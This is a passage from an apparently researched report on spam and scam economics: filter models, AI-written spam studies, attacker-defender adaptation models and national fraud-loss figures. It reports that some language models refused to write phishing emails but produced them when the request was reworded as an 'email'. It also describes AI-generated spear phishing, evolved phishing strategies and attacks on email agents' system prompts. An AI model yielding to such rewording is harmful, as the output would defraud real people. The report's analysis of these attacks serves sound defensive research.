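At the lower price, which is roughly what botnet operators charged, the new filters shift spam onto people who don't have them. At ten times that price they protect everybody, because it is no longer worthwhile for the spammer to send enough messages to get past them. Reshef and Solan conclude that filters alone will not work and that the cost of sending has to rise. Reshef worked for an anti-spam company, but the proof does not depend on that. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the fact that spammers are easier to recognise when they send more copies, which helps filters.

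*Spam* (Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto, 2008) gives a worse result for filter users. Its spammer needs one message to arrive in each inbox and sends several variants in the hope that one will. Suppose the invented scammer from the break-even calculation, who gains 50 cents on average from each unprotected person he reaches, pays 0.3 cents per message. Without a filter, he sends one message per person. Against a filter that blocks 90% of messages, he sends 27 variants, and an average of 2.7 reach each inbox, more than with no filter. Against a 99% filter, he sends 51, and an average of about half a message arrives. If the filter blocks more than 99.4%, he sends nothing.

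The two models disagree about filter users because Eaton and colleagues assume that one message is enough if nothing blocks it, while Reshef and Solan's spammers already send repeated messages because one rarely persuades anyone. The variants also need independent chances of getting through. That was doubtful when spammers swapped a few words, but it is more plausible when a language model rewrites the whole text.

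*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* (2009) reaches the same pessimistic conclusion through a different mechanism. It describes spammers as competing for a limited stock of readers' attention, as fishing boats compete for fish. Better filters leave the inbox less cluttered, so each message that gets through is worth more, which attracts new spammers. The article proposes corrupting the spammers' information instead, with large numbers of robotic email accounts that answer spam and waste its senders' money. These accounts are an early version of the AI decoys in the scambaiting model.

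By contrast, Eaton and colleagues describe a model by Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash in which a perfect filter reduces spam, because fewer messages reach anyone and sending is worth less. These results are compatible. Spammers can respond to a filter that blocks most messages by sending more, but sending becomes pointless when the filter blocks nearly all of them. The level of filtering at which spam starts to fall depends on the cost per message.

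Spam's share of email has followed roughly that path. Eaton and colleagues collected the figures for 2001 to 2007, and the latest figure is from the security company Kaspersky (2026).

| Year | Share of email that was spam | Spam messages per genuine message |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | 0.1 |
| 2003 | 50% | 1 |
| 2007 | up to 90% | up to 9 |
| About 2010 | 88% | 7 |
| 2025 | 45% | 0.8 |

Spam grew enormously while filters were spreading, and its share of email fell after filters had become very good. This is consistent with filters first leading spammers to send more and then discouraging them, but it doesn't prove either effect. Botnets made sending spam cheaper in the first period, and companies sent more newsletters and notifications in the second, which lowers spam's share even if the amount of spam stays the same. The companies that publish these figures also measure different streams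 of mail.

### What a price per message does

Nobody has properly tested the proposals to make email senders pay a tiny fee, put down a deposit that the recipient could keep, or have their computers spend a few seconds solving a puzzle. Each scheme works only once most people use it, and few people will adopt it before then. Microsoft included computational puzzles in Outlook 2007, but senders never needed them.

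Text messages offer a natural experiment on how the price of sending affects spam. Reiley and Rao report that spam remained below 1% of texts in the United States, where a message often cost $0.10, and that one source put it near 30% in China, where messages were far cheaper. Ten cents is about 4,000 times the cost of a botnet delivery. At ten cents per text, a spammer who makes $50 per sale needs one sale per 500 texts to break even.

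The direction agrees with every model so far, but the two countries also differ in their laws, their phone companies and how easily people can buy anonymous SIM cards. The Chinese figure also comes from a single source. Bulk scam texts from SIM boxes have since become common in Britain, which supports the price explanation.

A charge that stops spam may not stop scams. Ten cents (about 8p) a text would make pharmacy adverts unprofitable, but the "Hi mum" scam would still be profitable even if it earned only a third of the 66p per text estimated earlier.

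### From ChatGPT to 2026

The large providers have returned to verifying senders' identity. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders (for Gmail, those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day) to authenticate their mail, make unsubscribing easy, and keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mailboxes in May 2025. Authentication took about twenty years to go from a voluntary standard to a compulsory one, and the change was possible only because a few providers could refuse mail from anyone who did not comply. The rules do little against a hijacked account or a criminal who sends fifty careful emails from his own domain.

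The best evidence on how spammers use AI comes from a study by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda. They collected hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They couldn't know for certain which emails AI had written, but they assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They used this early mail to measure how often their AI-text detectors wrongly flagged human writing, then ran the detectors on the rest.

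Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-written share of spam rose steadily to 51% by April 2025. The share reached only 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks an employee to transfer money. Both figures are conservative estimates from the most precise detector, so the true shares are probably higher. The sample also includes only emails that Barracuda's own systems caught, so it leaves out any messages that AI helped get past them.

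AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but they conveyed no more urgency. Some of the AI-written emails were rewordings of one another, which suggests that spammers were testing which version got past filters or drew more clicks. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails, not changing their strategies. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor involved in the study, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that this was no cause for worry as long as AI-generated spam remained text.

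That assessment is reasonable for spam. Writing never limited spammers, and Storm's software already produced a unique version of each email in 2008. Kaspersky's figure of 45% for 2025 doesn't suggest a surge either, although a share can't show the total volume. Business email compromise is different, because each message may need research and care. The slow uptake could mean that AI adds little to this work, or that these criminals had not changed their habits by early 2025.

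More recent reports describe attacks that are harder for older kinds of filter to catch. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) describes malicious files that behave identically but have different fingerprints, which makes lists of known threats less useful. Conversational attacks, which contain no link or attachment and only ask for a reply or some routine action, made up 18% of malicious emails in 2025. They give a filter less to examine, and the theft may happen several replies later.

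### Which outcome spam reached

For the people who receive it, spam became a stable annoyance. A new trick such as image spam, or a new supply of addresses, caused a surge, then providers blocked it after hours or months and spam returned to a tolerable level. Users already experienced spam this way by 2007, and neither botnets nor language models seem to have changed their experience much.

Between 2001 and 2007, the number of spam messages per genuine message doubled about every ten months, and then the growth stopped. Harm did not grow nearly as fast, because filters improved at the same time. Anyone who measured only attack volume would have seen runaway growth and overestimated the harm.

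Spam filters have not produced collective immunity either. Spammers still send nearly half of all email, so a person who switched off every filter would receive almost one spam message for each genuine one. In 2010 the ratio was about seven to one. A weak filter now has far less to catch, which may give its users some indirect protection, but the two ratios come from different sources, so the comparison is only a hint.

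Spam was easier to contain than scams are likely to be, partly because email passes through servers that can read it, and a few companies run those servers for most users. Operators of encrypted messaging apps have only the sender and the traffic pattern to work with, and phone companies have less.

Spam also had to be sent in bulk. A campaign that needs 12.4 million emails to make one sale can't avoid trap accounts and blacklists. The "Hi mum" scam may need only about a thousand texts per payment, and a romance scammer needs far fewer first messages than a pharmacy spammer does. Filters have less to learn from before a small campaign makes its money.

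Each success is also worth more to a scammer than to a spammer. Storm's customers spent about $100 each, and the seller kept perhaps half of that. British parents who fall for "Hi mum" lose around £800, and many fraud victims lose much more, so scammers can still profit against much better filters. Filter failures also do more harm. A spam message takes a few seconds to delete, so society could tolerate 2% of spam getting through. With a filter that leaks 2%, the invented scammer would lose money at 3 cents a message, but at 0.3 cents he would still earn back more than three times what he spends.

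## Which side adapts faster when both use AI

The share of attacks that gets past a filter depends partly on how quickly engineers block new tricks. AI could help criminals invent tricks faster and help engineers block them faster, so its effect on harm depends on which speeds up more.

### The cost of being late

If *k* new kinds of attack appear each year, and each does harm *h* per day until defenders block it after an adaptation lag of τ days, then

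yearly harm = *k* × *h* × τ

Suppose 50 new kinds of attack appear each year, each costs victims $1 million a day until it is blocked, and the lag before blocking is seven days. Yearly harm is then $350 million. If AI lets criminals invent ten times as many kinds and lets defenders block each one in a tenth of the time, harm stays at $350 million. But the lag probably can't keep shrinking, because somebody has to notice an attack before anyone can block it. If the lag can't fall below one day, 500 kinds a year do $500 million of harm, and any further increase in new kinds raises harm in proportion.

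The formula treats daily harm as constant, but it can grow because other criminals tend to copy a trick that works. If daily harm doubles every two days, cutting the lag from seven days to three and a half reduces the total by 77% rather than by half. On the other hand, ten times as many kinds of attack would not produce ten times as many victims, so *h* would probably fall as *k* rises.

### What runaway harm requires

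In this model, harm stops rising when *k* stops rising. Harm can drive its own growth only if the money or data that criminals steal lets them launch more or better attacks, and defenders can't shorten the lag enough to match.

Suppose criminals reinvest 10% of what they take, and a new kind of attack costs them $1 million to develop and launch. Each kind takes $7 million before defenders block it, so it pays for 0.7 of a new one. If another 15 new kinds appear each year for unrelated reasons, the total settles at 15 / (1 − 0.7) = 50 a year, as in the example above. In general, each kind of attack pays for

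*a* × *h* × τ / *D*

new ones, where *a* is the share that criminals reinvest and *D* is the cost of a new kind. This number works like a reproduction number, and harm runs away when it is above 1.

| Case | Cost of a new kind | Lag | New kinds that each one pays for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 million | 7 days | 0.7 | Settles at 50 kinds and $350 million a year |
| AI halves the cost | $0.5 million | 7 days | 1.4 | Grows by 40% per round of reinvestment |
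| AI halves the cost and the lag | $0.5 million | 3.5 days | 0.7 | Settles at 50 kinds and $175 million |
| AI does its part for free, other costs remain | $0.8 million | 7 days | 0.875 | Settles at 120 kinds and $840 million |
| The same, with a shorter lag | $0.8 million | 5 days | 0.625 | Settles at 40 kinds and $200 million |

The last two rows assume that $800,000 of the original cost is spent on accounts, phone numbers and money mules, which AI does little to make cheaper. Under that assumption, even free AI would not start runaway growth, although it would more than double the harm. If the lag were already at its one-day minimum, defenders could not respond to cheaper attacks by speeding up, and runaway growth would start once a new kind of attack cost less than $100,000.

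The evidence that criminals can turn profits into better attacks is mixed. Stolen accounts and card details help with further scams, but a lack of money doesn't seem to be holding back AI phishing tools. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues estimate in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* that their tool took 260 hours to build, worth about $16,000. By the estimate given earlier, British parents lose that much to "Hi mum" scammers in about two days. A gang that can easily afford such a tool would spend extra profits mostly on more attacks of the same kind, until it ran short of victims or mule accounts.

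The assumption that defenders cannot speed up is doubtful for email, where blacklists caught most of the Storm botnet's computers within hours. It is more plausible for encrypted messages, because the phone network cannot read them however good its AI is.

### Who learns from more attacks

Attackers might also pull ahead by learning faster. Li and Liao (2025), in *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?*, simulate this for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One attacker faces nine organisations over 100 rounds. Each player has an AI level, which starts at 0.5 and changes every round. If *x* is the attacker's level divided by the target's, an attack succeeds with probability

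1 − e^(−*x*)

This is 63% when the two are equal. The targets' data is worth between 100 and 900, and an attack costs 20% of that value. The attacker raises the next demand by 10% after a victim pays and lowers it by 10% after a refusal. Profits go into the budget for the next round.

In the run that Li and Liao present, the attacker's money grows, and his AI finishes ahead of the AI of six targets and behind that of three. They think this is probably because he learns from all nine targets, while each target learns only from its own dealings with him. They conclude that attackers may keep a financial incentive to attack however advanced the defenders' AI becomes.

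The paper's equations contradict this conclusion. An attack costs 20% of the data's value and the ransom can't exceed that value, so an attack loses money once the target's AI level is about 4.5 times the attacker's. Profits also don't lead to runaway growth in this game. Attacking all nine targets costs 900 a round, and the attacker has no use for more money than that because AI training is free. The attacker can never take more than 4,500 in a round.

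The advantage of learning from many targets is also hard to find in the equations as printed. The attacker's learning depends on the share of his attacks that succeeded, not on how many he made. That share is multiplied by a random factor that is as likely to be negative as positive, so a higher success rate makes his AI level more erratic but doesn't make it rise faster on average. Li and Liao report three patterns that held in all their simulations, but the attacker's lead over most targets is not one of them. That lead could partly be luck, since one lucky attacker would pull ahead of many targets at once.

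Their idea could still be right in practice. They point out that ransomware gangs share tools, while companies often keep quiet about breaches for legal reasons or to protect their reputation. Consumers differ because an email or phone company sees the attacks on all its customers.

Suppose a scam goes to a million people, one in 1,000 recipients pays, one in 500 reports it, and a provider needs 20 reports before it can block the scam. If people learn only from their own experience, 1,000 pay. If one provider serves everyone, it gets 20 reports after about 10,000 messages, by which time about ten people have paid. If ten providers of equal size each wait for their own 20 reports, about 100 people pay. If the providers share reports, the number falls back to about ten.

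This calculation assumes that the provider can block the scam immediately and recognise the remaining messages as the same scam. An AI that words every message differently makes them harder to recognise, but they still have to direct victims to a destination such as a website, phone number or bank account. A provider can group messages by destination even when their wording has nothing in common.

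### Phishing that evolves against simulated victims

*Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki, 2025) simulates phishing tactics evolving against an AI victim. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, played both attacker and victim. Each round had 15 strategies, written as instructions for composing a social media message with a link. The model wrote three messages per strategy and then, as the victim, rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was to click. The three best strategies carried over to the next round unchanged. The program made nine new ones by combining earlier strategies and three by adding an idea from a list of 250 psychological theories.

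When the victim knew nothing about phishing, the rating of a typical strategy rose from about 4.6 to 7 over 30 rounds. Early messages promised exclusive discounts, while later ones flattered the victim's expertise and appealed to their values. A victim who had read the British government's advice on spotting scams was harder to persuade, but ratings still rose slowly as the strategies stopped using the warning signs listed in that advice.

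In the last experiment, the victim model also learned, reading the ten most persuasive messages after each round and updating its notes on what to watch for. Ratings fell sharply between rounds 2 and 4, recovered gradually, fell again around round 17 and rose from round 24. The strategies became more varied over time, while the victim's notes settled into general advice. Sato and colleagues see this as an inherent advantage for attackers.

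The attacker's advantage comes partly from the design, since the attacker keeps 15 strategies and the victim has one set of notes. A filter, by contrast, can store a separate rule for every attack it has seen. The victim also never receives genuine messages, so being suspicious never leads it to reject one. Thirty rounds are too few to tell whether the swings would fade, as they do in some of the game models, or continue.

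Simulated victims are useful for finding weaknesses cheaply, such as warnings that only teach people the last generation of tricks, but they can't be used to estimate how many real people would click. Llama both wrote and judged the messages, so the strategies may have evolved to suit its judgments. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real people is uncertain. The link also led to an address on Amazon's real website, so much of what evolved may have been better advertising.

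### Language models as attackers and as filters

Heiding and colleagues tested language models on both sides, and did send the messages to people. Their February 2026 journal article is the full account of the 101-person test mentioned earlier. They recruited volunteers around universities with flyers and emails, offered them $5, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work. An AI agent built mainly on GPT-4o then searched the web for information about the people in the AI groups, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, wrote the emails to them.

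| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% |

With about 25 people per group, the true rate for AI emails could be from about 35% to 71%. The comparison with experts is also weak, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, about a research project, and a formatting mistake turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of the 24 copies. Eight of the 11 people who received those copies clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

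The AI's profile of the target was accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. A person took about 34 minutes per target to find the information and write an email, but under three minutes to check the AI's work. Full automation cost about four cents per email.

The 54% click rate is far above the 10% for AI-personalised messages at Braunschweig, probably because these volunteers expected emails and had supplied details that made them easy to find. Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to thefts averaging $136, and calculate that at the 54% rate a criminal needs about 9,900 targets to recover the cost of the tool. At a 10% rate, the criminal would need about 69,000.

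Several models refused to write phishing emails but wrote them when the researchers asked for an "email" instead. The email providers' spam filters blocked none of the AI-written emails, although they had blocked some ordinary spam in a pilot. The researchers sent their emails in batches of ten from newly bought domains, so the filters had few repeated messages to recognise.

They then tested language models as filters, giving five models 20 emails each in the third quarter of 2024. The models detected more phishing when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked its purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 20 correctly when asked about suspicion, but Mistral Large raised many false alarms.

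A larger test used 381 emails, 363 of them phishing. Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing emails from public collections and a researcher's inbox. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11% of the genuine ones. It caught just one of the 50 phishing emails that Claude had written for invented targets.

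There were only 18 genuine emails, so Claude's actual false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Even a low rate matters because most email is genuine. If 1% of messages are phishing, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate blocks about as many genuine messages as fake ones. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 genuine messages with no false alarms. The phishing emails were also less varied than their number suggests, since 301 of them came from the same AI tool and prompt template.

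Screening email with AI can cost defenders more than phishing costs attackers, because a filter has to read the genuine emails too. Heiding and colleagues calculate that, at 2025 prices, screening 1,000 emails costs $3.36 with GPT-5 and $8.94 with Claude Opus, or less than a cent per email. If 1% of email is phishing, defenders spend 34 to 89 cents on screening for each phishing email, while the attacker spends about five cents to write and send it.

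A cheap filter that passes only the most suspicious 5% of messages to the language model would cut the screening cost to between 2 and 4.5 cents. However, *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism*, a 2026 paper on filtering, gives a reason to worry that the filter may miss the attacks that matter most.

The AI-written phishing emails in that paper were closer in meaning to genuine email than older phishing emails were, which makes them harder for older kinds of filter to catch.

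### AI filters on real messages

Phishing detectors that score highly in studies often do worse under new conditions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 44 studies of AI-written phishing and defences against it. Several detectors were at least 98% accurate, but performance fell substantially when the messages came from a different AI model, subject area or language. About 60% of the datasets were private or impossible to reproduce, and about 40% of the studies were unclear about where their genuine emails came from. Chen and colleagues also found that systems that judge a message's intention often flag legitimate messages.

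Real scam messages are harder to classify than the emails in most of these tests. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 2,742 messages, mainly from screenshots that people had posted online or submitted to the researchers. The models had to label each message a scam, clean or uncertain. The best two got 64% and 65% right, while calling everything a scam would have scored 47%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones probably do better. The tested models also did better on unfamiliar scams than an older type of classifier trained on scam messages, which should shorten the delay before defenders can detect new kinds of scam.

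Human experts marked 29% of the messages as uncertain because they couldn't decide without further information, such as the sender's address. A better model can't recover information that isn't in the text, so much of the remaining improvement may have to come from checking senders, links and payment accounts.

Criminals have also moved some of the deception out of the email's text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analysed 2.9 million phishing emails reported between June 2025 and June 2026. About 13% carried an image, PDF or calendar invitation. Emails with PDFs had much shorter text, which leaves little for a filter that scans only the body. Nearly two-thirds of the PDFs were invoice-themed, impersonated a private company and asked the reader to make contact offline, usually by phone.

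Among phishing emails about invoices, the share that asked for offline contact rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. The 2015 figure comes from an older collection of emails, so part of the rise may reflect the change in sources. If the shift is real, it is a form of displacement, because email filters cannot screen the phone calls that follow. None of the detection tests described here covered live calls, so they provide little evidence of how well AI would protect people during them.

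Defenders can still use what these emails have in common. No single theme accounted for more than 21.3% of them, but 73% asked the reader to follow a link. Of the calendar invitations that contained a phone number, 97.8% repeated one from the email's text. These findings from Park and colleagues offer some support for blocking the sites and phone numbers that emails direct people to, instead of filtering by wording.

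### The case that attackers gain first

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will help attackers more in the short term, and that the balance could later shift towards defenders. The argument covers all cyberattacks, and some parts apply to scams better than others.

Many defensive tools also help attackers. Either side can use a program that finds weaknesses in software, and a scammer can use a scam detector to test his messages before sending them.

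They also argue that mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one success and can try again after a failure, while a defender has to stop every attack without blocking legitimate activity. Scam filters also have to avoid blocking legitimate messages, but the point about a single success mostly doesn't apply to scams, because one break-in can expose a whole company, while a scam text that gets past a filter usually harms one person. A filter that stops 99% of scam texts prevents about 99% of the losses, if the texts that get through are no more convincing than the rest.

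Their third reason is that defences take a long time to install. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to install software fixes. An email provider can change a filter for all its customers much faster. Hospitals are a closer comparison for defences that need cooperation between companies, as when banks and phone operators have to agree on how to share reports.

In the longer run, they expect defenders to benefit from early access to new models, from AI that finds and fixes weaknesses before criminals do, and from tougher law enforcement. Large organisations also have more computing power and expertise than most criminals. In software, each repaired weakness makes the next one harder to find. People's tendency to trust can't be fixed in the same way, so this part of the argument gives less reason to expect scams to decline eventually.

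Heiding and colleagues also expect attackers to benefit first, because criminals can use AI immediately while organisations have to change their systems and win their users' trust. But the small share of AI-written messages in business email compromise and the hand-sent messages from scam compounds suggest that criminals can be slow to adopt AI too.

Slow defenders matter more than the average lag suggests. If 90% of people have providers that block a new attack within a day and 10% have providers that take 60 days, the average lag is 6.9 days. The people with slow providers suffer 87% of the harm, even if criminals don't target them. Total harm would fall by only 13% if the fast providers blocked attacks instantly, but by 78% if the slow providers cut their lag to six days.

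Access to good AI is also unequal. In tests by Topcuoglu and colleagues, a small version of Llama 3.1 got 50% of messages right with a simple prompt and 57% with a better one, while the large version got 65%. Filters for encrypted messages would have to run on the user's phone, which has room only for small models, and cheap phones have the least room. People who use less common languages may also get weaker protection, because detectors transfer badly between languages.

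### Many users behind one filter

A shared filter's mistakes reach everyone who relies on it, as at Braunschweig, and AI agents that handle email can spread mistakes in the same way. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that these agents can fail on more than 97% of phishing messages when their standing instructions are badly chosen. In phishing simulations, roughly 9% to 20% of people fail. The 97% comes from instructions that the researchers deliberately searched for, so ordinary mistakes should usually do less damage. Still, if a provider gives every customer's agent the same instructions, all its customers share any weakness in them.

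Using several different filters would limit the damage from one company's mistake, but it does less against a criminal who looks for gaps. Suppose each filter misses 2% of new variants of a scam message, and the criminal can test variants on his own accounts until one gets through. He needs about 50 attempts to get past one filter and 500 to get past all ten if he faces ten filters with unrelated weaknesses. At three cents per variant, that is $1.50 or $15. The cost of opening test accounts, and the chance that tests alert the provider, probably deter him more than the cost of the messages does.

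Criminals would find it harder to test their messages in advance against filters that differ for every user. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) proposes a system that retrieves some of a user's past legitimate emails, adds current information about the reputation of the links and domains, and has a language model judge the new message against both. This is meant to reduce the false alarms that language models often raise on their own. But it would also mean that a criminal's test account would not reproduce his target's filter, because he doesn't have the target's old emails. In this way the filters resemble the prinia's varied eggs. The protection would be weaker if the criminal had hijacked an account and could read its mail, and weakest for new users, who have no past messages to compare with.

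## What national loss figures show

Reported losses rose in 2025 in the United States, Australia and Britain, but losses in the three countries have followed different trends since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI had given criminals a lasting advantage over filters and banks, losses should be growing wherever criminals can use it.

The American figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which adds up complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) combines reports that Australians made to five organisations. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body of British banks, gives a separate series for authorised payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money.

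| Year | United States, internet crime | Australia, scams | UK, authorised payment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | no figure | £421 million |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | A$1.8 billion | £583 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | A$3.1 billion | £485 million |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | A$2.7 billion | £460 million |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | A$2.03 billion | £484 million |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | A$2.18 billion | £576 million |

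The loss totals in the three series are not comparable, because the American series includes some hacking and extortion, while the British series leaves out theft from cards, even when the criminal talked the victim into giving up a passcode.

### American losses since 2020

American losses rose by 26% in 2025, and complaints rose by 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597. Losses have doubled in three years, so reported harm has not held steady, and there is no sign of collective immunity. Of the three outcomes, these figures look most like runaway harm.

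AI is unlikely to have started this growth, because it was faster before chatbots. Losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% over the next three years. If AI had set off runaway growth, the rate should have risen or at least held steady after 2022.

Most of the growth since 2020 came from larger losses per complaint, which rose from an average of about $5,300 to $20,700, while the number of complaints rose by only 27%. Fake cryptocurrency investments accounted for $7.2 billion in 2025, about a third of the total. The FBI attributes these scams largely to the forced-labour compounds in Southeast Asia, where Gressel and colleagues found workers using ChatGPT. AI may therefore have helped the scammers, but this type of scam existed before such chatbots.

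Losses from business email compromise are a better test of the effect of AI-written text, since the crime depends on a convincing email. They were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025, a rise of 3% in two years. This small rise fits the finding that AI had written only 14% of such emails by April 2025, and it also suggests that poor writing was not holding these criminals back.

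### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is 2% of complaints and about 4% of losses.

The AI share may be too low because most victims can't tell whether software wrote the messages they received. The FBI makes this point about investment scams, where complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. People notice a cloned voice or a fake celebrity video more easily than a well-written AI chat. When Gallup asked victims directly, they said 12% of the scams they described involved AI or a deepfake, but these answers are also guesses.

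The figure also doesn't measure how much of the loss AI caused. A complaint gets the label if it contains any reference to AI, so one about a fake fund that promised "AI trading" could count even if the criminals used no AI. Where they did use it, they might have stolen the same money without it.

If all $893 million in losses with the AI label were new in 2025 and caused by AI, they would explain about a fifth of that year's $4.3 billion rise. AI's true contribution could be larger if scammers used it on many victims who never suspected it. The FBI has no comparable figure for earlier years, so there is no trend to examine yet.

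### Australia's fall and the coordinated response

Australian scam losses peaked in 2022, fell by about a third over the next two years and rose by 7.8% in 2025. In July 2023 the government opened the National Anti-Scam Centre, which is part of the consumer regulator and passes scam reports between banks, phone companies, online platforms and police. By the end of 2025 it had more than 40 data-sharing arrangements.

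The centre also refers scam websites for removal, and over 7,500 came down in 2025. It runs temporary taskforces on one type of scam at a time, including one on fake job offers that removed 29,000 social media accounts. Phone companies have had to block scam calls since 2020, and later scam texts. They reported blocking 493 million calls and 154 million texts in 2025. Banks have been introducing a check that compares the payee name a customer enters with the name on the account.

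Some Australian companies have also begun using the AI decoys that Satyam and colleagues modelled. Commonwealth Bank runs thousands of them to collect information about scammers' methods. A trial by the phone company TPG has kept scammers talking to bots for a combined seven months. Neither company gives figures for the effect on scammers' earnings, the subject of the model.

Defenders seem to have caught up with a surge, but it is less clear how much of the fall the new centre caused. Losses fell by 13% in 2023, when the centre existed for only half the year, and British losses fell by 21% between 2021 and 2023 without such a centre.

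The regulator, the ACCC, says losses remain 29.7% below their peak, though its deputy chair, Catriona Lowe, says much more needs to be done. The Consumer Action Law Centre, which advises victims, is more critical. It describes slow and inconsistent responses from banks and a system that struggles to keep pace with scams. In the last three months of 2025, 32% of its callers who had lost money said that banks or lenders were holding them liable for debts from the scam. The two views can both be right, because a fall in total losses does little for a victim whose bank refuses a refund. Parliament passed a law in February 2025 that will place duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms, but by March 2026 the government had not formally designated those industries.

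Between 2022 and 2024, Australian losses fell by 35% while American losses rose by 61%, even though criminals targeting either country could use the same chatbots. This is good evidence that AI doesn't make growing losses inevitable. The figures don't support collective immunity either, since criminals were still making hundreds of millions of calls that phone companies had to block.

### Did Australian scammers change channels?

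Scamwatch, the centre's public reporting service, received 77,365 reports of text-message scams in 2024 and 29,058 in 2025. Over the same period, losses to scams that began online rose from A$130.1 million to A$158.5 million. The most obvious explanation is that scammers moved from texts to websites and social media.

The losses don't fit that reading very well. Text scams took only A$14 million in 2024, and this rose to about A$18 million in 2025 despite the fall in reports, so the texts that disappeared had probably earned little. Displacement from phone calls is more plausible, since losses from calls fell by A$34.7 million while online and text losses together rose by about A$32 million. The match could be a coincidence, because the reports don't show whether the same gangs were behind both changes, and Scamwatch records only a small part of national losses.

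It is also uncertain whether harm in Australia rose in 2025. Combined losses to the five costliest types of scam fell by 9%. The whole increase in recorded losses came from the "other" category, which grew by A$290 million, and some of that growth reflects changes in counting. The securities regulator recorded A$42 million more than in 2024, which the National Anti-Scam Centre attributes to a simpler reporting form and one case with many overseas victims. The banks' data exchange stopped disclosing which banks contribute, so outsiders cannot check whether new members added to the total. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, which surveys people whether or not they reported a scam, estimated about 80,000 fewer scam victims in the year to June 2025 than in the year before.

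### Britain's refund rule

British losses in 2025 were 19% higher than in 2024 and almost the same as in 2021, but the mix of scams had changed. Between 2021 and 2025, losses to criminals who divert a payment meant for someone genuine, for instance by posing as a bank, a supplier or a relative, fell from £284 million to £139 million. Losses to fake sellers, fake investments, romance scams and advance-fee scams rose from £299 million to £437 million.

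Banks have better tools against diverted payments, because a name check can reveal that the account belongs to someone else. The check doesn't help a victim who believes in a fake investment and pays the person he meant to pay. The £145 million fall and the £138 million rise nearly cancel out, as they would if losses were being displaced around a stable equilibrium. But displacement alone can't explain the jump in 2025, when diverted payments fell by £21 million and the other group rose by £113 million.

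Investment losses are hard to link to recent events because UK Finance counts a loss when the bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened. Some of the money in the 2025 figure left victims' accounts well before that year.

Since October 2024 British payment firms have had to refund victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. Britain is the only country with such a requirement, according to the Reuters journalist Phoebe Seers. The rule gives the receiving bank a direct reason to find and close mule accounts, which would raise the criminals' cost of collecting money. It also makes one organisation bear the losses of many customers, unlike in the cuckoo model, where each host bears only its own.

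The rule has helped victims. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the rule's first 18 months, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases. The figure for 2024 was about 61%, although it covers somewhat different payments.

The reimbursement rule's effect on fraud is harder to determine. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent review that found lower fraud losses in the first year. UK Finance, whose members pay the refunds, argues that reimbursement is not stopping the fraud, and its own total rose by £92 million. Both findings can be right, because the rule excludes some payments that UK Finance counts. Which? (2026) says the increase was sharpest in international transfers and transfers within the same bank, neither of which the rule covers. This could be displacement,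 with criminals steering victims towards these payments.

A common worry is that refunds will make people less careful. The regulator sees no sign of this, since firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. But this is weak evidence, because the rejection rate depends on how willing firms are to accuse their customers of carelessness, and they may have become less willing.

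Refunds also make victims' losses differ from criminals' income. After refunds and recovered money, British victims lost £212 million in 2024 and £222 million in 2025, a rise of 5%. The amount criminals tricked people into sending rose by 19%. That amount, minus whatever banks freeze in time, determines whether another attack is profitable.

### More victims or larger losses

Total losses can rise because criminals fool more people or because they take more from each victim. The table splits the change from 2024 to 2025 into those two parts.

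| Series | Cases | Loss per case | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all complaints | +17% | +7% | +26% |
| US, investment fraud | +52% | −14% | +32% |
| US, business email compromise | +16% | −5% | +10% |
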